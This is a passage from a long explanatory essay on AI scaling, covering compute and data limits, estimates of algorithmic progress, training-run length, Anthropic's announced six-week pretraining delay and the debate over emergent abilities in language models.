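Other limits are physical. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the power used by a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so a company can't add capacity quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory), rather than the processors themselves, limited chip production in 2025. Epoch AI also expects training runs to reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Without that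 increase, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

Data could become a limit even if compute did not. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, making the best use of five times the compute requires about 2.2 times as much text. If compute grew fivefold each year, a run five years from now would need about 50 times as much text as one today. If good text ran short, the loss would fall more slowly than the compute law predicts, because that law assumes the best split between model size and data.

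### Better algorithms and effective compute

Effective compute, which also counts efficiency gains from better algorithms and data, has grown even faster. If efficiency grows exponentially at a rate h, g + h replaces g in the loss formula. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency on top of fivefold yearly growth in compute shortens the halving time for reducible loss from 2.4 years to 1.4, and a tenfold gain shortens it to one year.

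Ho describes two ways to estimate the gain. One is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and measure how fast the compute requirement fell. With few models at each level, this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

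The other way is to fit a statistical model. Ho and colleagues used

S = k·ln F + b

where S is the capability score, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within each generation had the same training recipe and differed mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. For leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. On these numbers, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 to the score each year, slightly less than better algorithms and data add. But the estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one.

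Other estimates vary just as much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates threefold a year for pretraining, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is near the top of the range. Its estimate is for matching a capability that some model already has, which can be much easier than reaching it first because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho found that published estimates, including their error bars, ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

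Ho suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers now filter their text carefully and generate much of it with other models. This matters for the loss formula because training on text that resembles test questions can raise test scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text. The tenfold figure mostly reflects test scores, so the one-year halving time is an illustration rather than a forecast.

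### Gains that grow with scale

Calculations of effective compute assume, as Ord's essay did, that an algorithmic improvement multiplies compute by the same factor whatever the size of the model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered improvements that instead change the scaling exponent and judged their effect negligible.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained small transformers with and without recent improvements, along with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate effects of the small improvements, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but the combined gain was only 7.9 times.

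The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, however, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Moving from the 2020 recipe for splitting compute to the Chinchilla recipe adds a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from two ideas that became more valuable as compute grew.

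The exact multipliers are not very reliable, though the direction of the result is more credible. The experiments used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the comparison for 2023 extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The multipliers are also sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and the calculation leaves out most improvements in data.

Whether algorithmic progress looks exponential can also depend on the baseline. Take a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token uses only part of the network. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year. Gundlach and colleagues take their advantage over ordinary transformers to be a constant factor of two, which means no growth against that baseline. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the factor of two is doubtful, as other experiments found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts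 models grows with scale.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, g and h are not independent, and slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to a literature review described by Epoch AI, the largest past advances needed a lot of compute just to develop and validate.

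Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees in principle but thinks the effect on companies' own estimates is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company will calculate a gain of 3.3 times. A fair test would hold compute constant by training a smaller version with the new methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that version, the true gain is 2.5 times.

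The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across a decade in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, so their larger effect doesn't contradict Davidson's example. But his conclusion rests on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

### When AI speeds up the research

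The rate h could also rise because AI systems do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The outcome depends on an elasticity, the percentage increase in the pace of improvement that follows a 1% increase in efficiency, with compute and human labour held fixed. With those inputs fixed, the growth rate falls over time if the elasticity is below one, stays constant if it is exactly one, and rises if it is above one. Only the middle case is exponential growth. This suggests that past exponential progress in algorithms depended heavily on growing numbers of researchers and growing compute for experiments.

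Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. They warn that this feedback could weaken, for instance if AI helps with coding but not with choosing what to investigate, or if researchers run short of compute for experiments.

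AI assistance can speed up progress well before that threshold. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Globaia. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence for the argument from scaling laws and compute. Most of it seems to come from the feedback that Amodei described in September.

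### What a slowdown would do to capability

Whitfill and colleagues modelled what happens to the time horizon if compute grows more slowly. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. As long as training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, this gives

growth rate of time horizon = s·(1 + q)·growth rate of compute

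Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% increase in effective compute, and q is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes with each unit of growth in experimental compute. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so the team infers that s is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon. The time horizon would still grow exponentially, but a doubling time of seven months, the historical average, would become fourteen. (Half the rate of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold growth, the square root of five, rather than 2.5-fold.)

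Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, an AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

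The team tested the model by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differed in size but not in method. After adjusting for differences between model families and tests, a single slope relating time horizon to compute on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the remaining variation. The trend bent slightly at the top. Adjusting for the larger Llama models being trained on the same amount of text as the smaller ones raised the share explained to 95%. Many of the time horizons were estimated from other test scores, and the team calls the evidence limited.

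The weakest assumption is that compute alone drives algorithmic progress. It rules out any speedup from AI researchers, but METR's estimate implies that one is already under way. The delays are therefore better read as what would happen if nothing made up for slower compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues' result supports part of the model, however, since algorithmic progress that depends on scale would slow along with compute growth.

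### Developers with small budgets

Compute also grows unevenly across developers, and whether this leads to a lasting gap in capability again depends on the score used to measure it. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. The second developer's effective compute still grows every year, because chips and shared algorithms improve for everyone.

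Suppose a developer with a fixed budget and a frontier developer start with the same model, and algorithms improve threefold a year. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer and fifteenfold for the frontier developer. With the corrected exponent, the difference in their losses widens for almost three years, to 21% of the starting reducible loss. It then shrinks to 6% after ten years, because both losses are approaching the same floor. But in the example of tasks with many steps, the frontier model can handle tasks 1.9 times as long as the fixed-budget model can after three years, and nearly nine times as long after ten.

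Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any score with a maximum. On a score without a maximum, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the score is proportional to the logarithm of compute, the gap widens by the same amount every year.

Which score matters depends on how the model is used. An engineer who gives an AI short coding tasks and checks each result will eventually see little difference between the two developers' models, while an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep needing the larger model. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer matters for beating humans, though it may still decide a match between two chess programs.

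## Training time is not training compute

A developer with a fixed budget might hope to keep up with richer competitors by training for longer. That does add compute, but the length of a run is only one of the four factors that determine how much:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it were never idle. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

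Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 such chips performs about 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a 100-day run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, would have taken this cluster about 145 days.

If the run lasts 200 days, the compute doubles. The reducible loss then falls by about 12%, from 0.050 to 0.044, with the corrected Chinchilla exponent, or by about 10% with DeepMind's original exponent. Even with the corrected exponent, halving the reducible loss on this cluster would take around 4,900 days, or more than 13 years.

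Suppose two laboratories both train for 100 days, one with 10,000 of these chips and the other with all 100,000. The larger cluster performs ten times as much computation in the same time, which makes the reducible loss 34% lower (0.050 instead of 0.075).

The same amount of compute can also take very different lengths of time to run. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about two weeks to train in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that xAI's supercomputer Colossus could repeat the run in under two hours, and the resulting model would be no better or worse.

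Even on the same chips, the longer of two runs doesn't always produce the better model. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens reaches the same loss as one with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens, but needs 5.5 times as much compute. On 1,000 of the chips above, training the small model would take 21 days and training the larger one less than four. Developers choose such long runs because the small model costs about a quarter as much to use afterwards, and a popular model answers many requests.

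### Six quantities that people call time

In the 100-day example, a well-balanced model would have about 1.7 trillion parameters and learn from 34 trillion tokens. Each training step processes one batch of text and then adjusts the parameters. With 34 million tokens per batch, the run would take a million steps of 8.6 seconds each.

Training time can mean days, steps or hours of chip use, and discussions of AI progress involve three more kinds of time. The table gives an example of each kind and a sentence in which it is confused with another.

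| Quantity | Example | Mistaken sentence | Mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 100 days | "Both laboratories trained for 100 days, so they paid for the same amount of chip time." | Chip-hours |
| Chip-hours (chips × hours) | 240 million | "This run used twice as many chip-hours, so it took twice as long." | Length of the run |
| Training steps | 1 million | "Loss barely fell in the second half of the steps, so next year's models will barely improve." | Calendar time between models |
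| Calendar time between models | 2 months | "The new model came out two months after the last one, so it took two months to train." | Length of the run |
| Time spent answering | 17 hours | "The model worked on the problem for 17 hours, so it has a 17-hour time horizon." | Human time per task |
| Human time per task (the time horizon) | 17 hours | "The model has a 17-hour time horizon, so it can't work for longer than that." | Time spent answering |

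Calendar time is misleading because a company can have several runs going at once. In December 2026, Anthropic published the losses of three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The dates alone don't show when the runs began.

The last two rows are easy to confuse because both are in hours and describe a finished model at work. Globaia puts the leading time horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 (METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks). That figure is how long the tasks take humans, and the AI may finish much sooner.

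### The curve inside one run

Loss falls quickly at the start of a training run, then slowly for a long time. The parameters are random at first, so the model treats all tokens as about equally likely. Ferbach and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, for which equal probabilities give a loss of ln 50,304, or about 10.8. The model can quickly remove much of that loss by learning which words are common and which often follow each other. The remaining improvements come from rarer patterns, each of which affects fewer predictions. The largest model in the study, with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for about 800,000 steps.

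The shape also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Ferbach and colleagues followed a common pattern, raising the rate during the first 2% of the steps and then lowering it gradually to a tenth of its peak. A high rate makes fast progress early on, but the steps overshoot, which keeps the loss higher than it needs to be. As the rate falls, the parameters settle and the loss drops further.

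The loss measured partway through a training run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. DeepMind's researchers saw this problem in the 2020 experiments.

Extrapolating the curve of one run is also different from extrapolating across models, because a model's size stays fixed during a run. By DeepMind's original constants, Chinchilla's loss was 1.92, of which 0.14 came from the limited amount of training text. Unlimited training could remove only that part, so the loss would level off at 1.78. A series of larger models, each with enough text, could keep approaching 1.69. Someone who saw only Chinchilla's curve might mistake 1.78 for the lowest loss any model could reach.

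Cotra and Denain's chart of OpenAI's losses shows a third kind of curve, because its horizontal axis is model release dates. The curve can steepen, as it did in early 2026, even though progress within each training run slows towards the end.

A better training method can also make each step improve the model more. Training programs normally average the adjustments suggested by recent batches over a window of fixed length. Ferbach and colleagues lengthened this window as the run went on. A standard method needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to match the result, and the advantage persisted in larger models.

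### A one-third power law in training time

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the long tail to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. Text is often highly predictable, as when "America" follows "the United States of". Softmax gives a token a probability close to 1 only if its score is far above the others, so the model has to learn large gaps between scores.

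Let β be the spread of the scores and τ the training time. Once β is large, but still well short of its target, the reducible loss is roughly proportional to 1/β. The gradient, which is the push that training gives to β, is the slope of the loss, so it is proportional to 1/β². That leads to the exponent in three steps:

- dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²
- β³ ∝ τ, so β ∝ τ^(1/3)
- reducible loss ∝ 1/β ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Training pushes the scores apart more weakly as they spread out. Doubling the training time then reduces this part of the loss by 21%, so halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training time.

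Liu and colleagues checked the derivation on a one-layer network that learned to imitate another network's probabilities over 128 possible outputs. The loss followed the one-third law when the target probabilities were peaked, with most of the weight on one output, but fell faster, roughly exponentially, when they were nearly flat. Even for peaked targets, the law holds only in the middle of training, because the loss falls exponentially once the network's probabilities are close to the target.

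The growing spread of scores can't fully explain the slowdown. In some runs with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, the loss followed the one-third law even though the spread hardly grew. Liu and colleagues think changes in the direction of the parameters, rather than their size, produced the same slowdown in those runs.

The "time" in this law is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. With a constant learning rate, it is proportional to the number of steps. With a schedule like Ferbach and colleagues', the first half of the steps contributes about 76% of the total and the last tenth only about 2%. On a chart with steps on the horizontal axis, the lower rate by itself makes the end of the loss curve look flatter. But the lower rate also reduces overshooting, an effect the derivation leaves out, and this lowers the loss. The law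 doesn't depend on how many days training takes. If an engineer switched to chips that were twice as fast and changed nothing else, the loss after each step would be the same, and the run would end in half the time.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, test the law on real language models and extend it to model size:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here m is the width of the network, ℓ is its number of layers, L₀ is the irreducible loss, and the other constants depend on the data and the design. Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies from many points in training. Each Pythia model levels off at its own loss. After they subtracted that level, the curves for models of different sizes fell on a single line, as the formula predicts. The evidence for the width and layer terms is weaker in this family because its sizes cover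 a narrow range.

When compute is split optimally between model size and training steps, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), so doubling the compute lowers it by 11%. The exponent, 0.167, lies between the two Chinchilla fits. At this optimal split, half of the reducible loss comes from the training-time term. Doubling the steps without enlarging the model would lower the total reducible loss by about 10%, almost as much. But each further doubling would lower it by less, because more training cannot remove the other half.

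Liu and Gore go further and argue that these exponents are fixed for current language models, whatever the details of the text. That is an ambitious conclusion for a position paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the method described earlier that enlarges a model during training and seems to improve the exponent. They also suggest that the number of steps limits pretraining more than the supply of new text does, so developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing text. If they are right, a shortage of data would matter less than the Chinchilla law implies.

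### Why ten million chips can't do it in a day

According to the compute identity, ten million chips can perform as much computation in one day as 100,000 chips can in 100 days. In practice, the model trained in one day would be much worse, because training steps have to happen in order, each starting from the parameters that the previous one produced. More chips can process more text in each step, but they can't perform step 500 before step 499.

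Larger batches help up to a point. The text in a batch is a sample, and the adjustment calculated from it is a noisy estimate of the best one. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate, so the model needs fewer steps. Once the estimate is accurate enough, more text improves it only slightly. The batch size around which this happens is called the critical batch size.

In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues described the trade-off with the formula

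(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, E is the amount of text processed on the way, and S_min and E_min are their smallest possible values. The table gives some combinations.

| Batch size (critical = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) | Text and compute (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Raising the batch size from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by 60% and increases compute by 60%. Raising it from 4 to 16 times the critical size cuts the steps by only 15% and more than triples the compute.

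Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size roughly doubled for every 13% fall in loss and reached one to two million tokens for their largest models. Better models can therefore use more chips at once, which has helped clusters grow. Liu and Gore also point out that the best learning rate grows only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times larger allows steps only twice as long.

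Communication between chips is the other obstacle. The chips have to combine their results after every step, and each has to receive the new parameters before the next step can start. In the 100-day example, a step takes 8.6 seconds. With a hundred times as many chips and the same batch, the calculations for a step would take 0.086 seconds, and exchanging the data would probably take longer. Utilisation would then fall sharply, and most of the extra chips' capacity would be wasted.

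A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares published utilisation figures for large runs and finds that they vary less than twofold over six years. Engineers made many improvements in that period, but the extra communication in growing clusters offset most of the gains. If that is right, developers got their extra compute from more chips, faster chips and longer runs, and hardly any from higher utilisation.

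### When a longer run stops paying

If extra chips bring problems, a developer could instead use fewer chips for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that this has a limit too, because a run lasting years would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and algorithms. They expected runs to stay shorter than 14 to 15 months.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to commit to its chips and methods when the run begins. If these improve at rate g, starting T years before the date means using technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gT). Effective compute is then proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is greatest at T = 1/g. This is the limit on the length of the run, and it gets shorter as progress gets faster.

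The table compares the limits in *The longest training run* with a recalculation in *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*. This later post disputes the argument but updates its estimate of algorithmic progress.

| What improves while a developer waits | Limit in 2022 | Recalculated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 43 months | 43 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 15 months | 10 months |
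| Chips and budget | 9 months | 9 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 2.5 months | 5.4 months |

The 2.5-month figure looks like a mistake, because the growth rates behind the other three rows of that column imply 6.5 months. The recalculated column is consistent.

In its 2025 update, Epoch AI assumed that the performance per dollar of chips improves 1.35-fold a year and that algorithms improve threefold. Then g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the limit is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit is shorter if the growing size of clusters is included. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI supercomputers have become 2.5 times more powerful each year since 2019, which together with threefold progress in algorithms gives a limit of about six months.

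With Epoch AI's numbers, a training run half the optimal length that ends on the same day still reaches 82% of the optimal run's effective compute, which raises the reducible loss by less than 4%. A developer can therefore start late, or fix a mistake and begin again, with little increase in loss.

The calculation also assumes that a run can't change once it has begun. A reader of *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save a run's state and can resume it on newer chips or with an improved training method. Developers who do this don't have to choose between starting now and using later technology. The objection weakens the limit but doesn't remove it, because some improvements require a different network, and saved parameters usually can't move to a new design unchanged.

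Companies rarely say how long their current training runs take, so recent figures come mostly from trends. In 2010 and 2011, the notable models in Epoch AI's data took between four hours and three weeks to train. Training time for notable models has since grown about 1.2-fold a year. The steeper 1.4-fold trend since 2020 would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI considers any date from August 2025 to September 2029 plausible. Counting back from May 2027 at that rate gives a training time of about seven and a half months in December 2026.

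Many leading models may train for much less time than that. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including models that advanced the frontier. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Anthropic may use fewer chips for longer, so the runs weren't necessarily short, but the figure shows that a leading model doesn't need half a year on a cluster that large.

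### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights (its parameters) against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) described it as an experiment with speed limits in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

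A day later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much smaller estimate. In the group's model of AI progress, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The six-week delay is to the start of one pretraining run, while the delay of two to three days is to the date when AI becomes able to do certain dangerous things. That date also depends on everything else the company does in the meantime. Lifland stresses that research and development continue. Researchers can keep testing algorithms, preparing data and training existing models with reinforcement learning.

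When the run starts, it benefits from that work. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of research add about 13% to the run's effective compute. At tenfold a year, they add about 30%. The January model should therefore be better than the November one would have been, and the company can make up for much of the delay. But it can't recover the use of a stronger model during those weeks, including that model's help with research.

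Even if the delay sets back capabilities as little as forecast, it still gives six weeks to improve security and alignment before training, which was Amodei's stated aim. Amodei's comparison with competitors is also about when a particular model is ready, and a company that releases it six weeks late may lose customers even if it catches up later.

It's not certain how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. The unreleased November model is consistent with that possibility but doesn't confirm it.

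A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it interrupts research. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If that rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effects add up because the wait applies to every new model, and it slows the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next.

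*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are modest for a rule that applies to every new AI model, because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

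## From lower loss to better task performance

In an early series of language models, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for the one with 13 billion, and 80% for the one with 175 billion. The loss of such models, by contrast, falls smoothly as they grow. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) presents this contrast as a puzzle. It is also a problem for premise 3, that lower loss brings greater capability in a known way.

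### What the average leaves out

The pretraining loss is an average over every token in the test text, while a task may depend on only a few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 90%, up from 10% with the old model. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002. Another model could lower the loss ten times as much by predicting names and punctuation better, and still be unable to do the calculations.

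If ℓ is a model's total loss on the tokens of the right answer, given the question, the model produces that answer with probability exactly e^(−ℓ). But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that ℓ differs from the pretraining loss. Some documents are easier to predict than others, and if the training text contains nothing like the question, ℓ also depends on how well the model generalises.

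The usual way to forecast a test score is to fit an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy, with a separate curve for each task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a small neural network whose inputs are the probabilities a language model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens and the model's accuracy so far. After the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The S-curves had an average error of 3.6 points, even though they used the true later losses.

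Hu and colleagues also tried a version of the network that received only the average token probability, and another with no information about loss. On eight of the ten benchmarks they list separately, the version with the average did worse than the one without loss information. For these tasks, the average added little to the information already in past accuracy, though most of the models were small, so this may not hold for frontier models.

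### One improvement on tasks of three lengths

The number of steps in a task also affects the shape of the curve. As in the earlier example, suppose one mistake ruins a task and each step succeeds independently with probability p. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 1-step task | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.93 | 93% | 48% | 0.07% |
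| 0.96 | 96% | 66% | 1.7% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As success per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the one-step score rises only slightly and the ten-step score climbs steadily. The hundred-step score stays near zero for most of that range and then rises sharply. A model with 0.90 success per step would probably fail all of a thousand hundred-step tasks, so a test of that size couldn't distinguish it from a model with no ability.

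The jump in the last column requires much more compute. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 means making a tenth as many errors. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, this would take 400,000 times as much compute, the same increase needed to remove 90% of that loss.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at about 10²³ FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing.

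One of their cases shows that a flat score does not always indicate a limit. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same general design, was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later beat chance.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps, because a test that counts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer fell even among small models whose scores were near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't involve long answers that could be partly right.

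A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring was the main cause. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p⁵. As p rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, the probability of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.03% to 3% to 33%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 4 to 2.5 to 1.

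"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden improvements depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. The sudden improvement became gradual when the score counted the tokens that needed correcting instead of the fully correct answers. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on a large collection of tests. The paper concedes in a footnote that a model's errors on different tokens are not really independent.

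Berti and colleagues doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good way to measure arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also object to the logarithmic axis on one of the charts, which can make a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

Other researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the same threshold appeared when they measured the probability the models gave the right option instead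 of accuracy.

Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks improved later because they were harder. Learning to answer multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to explain the delay, because a reading test in a similar format improved from the start and the word problems aren't multiple-choice. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenization.

Some problems have a hard threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing the scoring rule can't make that progress gradual, but a real benchmark mixes problems of many difficulties, which would make the thresholds less visible in the overall score.

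*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows how both sides could be partly right. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A developer who trains only one model at each size will therefore see a sudden improvement if a larger model happens to be in the successful group.

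The team saw the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it at random and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored at least 25%, about what guessing would get. The two groups were still visible when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times larger always scored around the guessing level or higher. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times, so it's unclear how much luck matters at that scale.

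Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it sounds, because public models differ in their data and training. Any jumps would come at different model sizes, and averaging over the models would smooth them out.

The metric critique explains many jumps and makes some of them predictable. But a person who needs a sum needs every digit to be right, so the sudden rise in fully correct answers is a real change in how useful the model is.

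### How multiple-choice scoring hides progress

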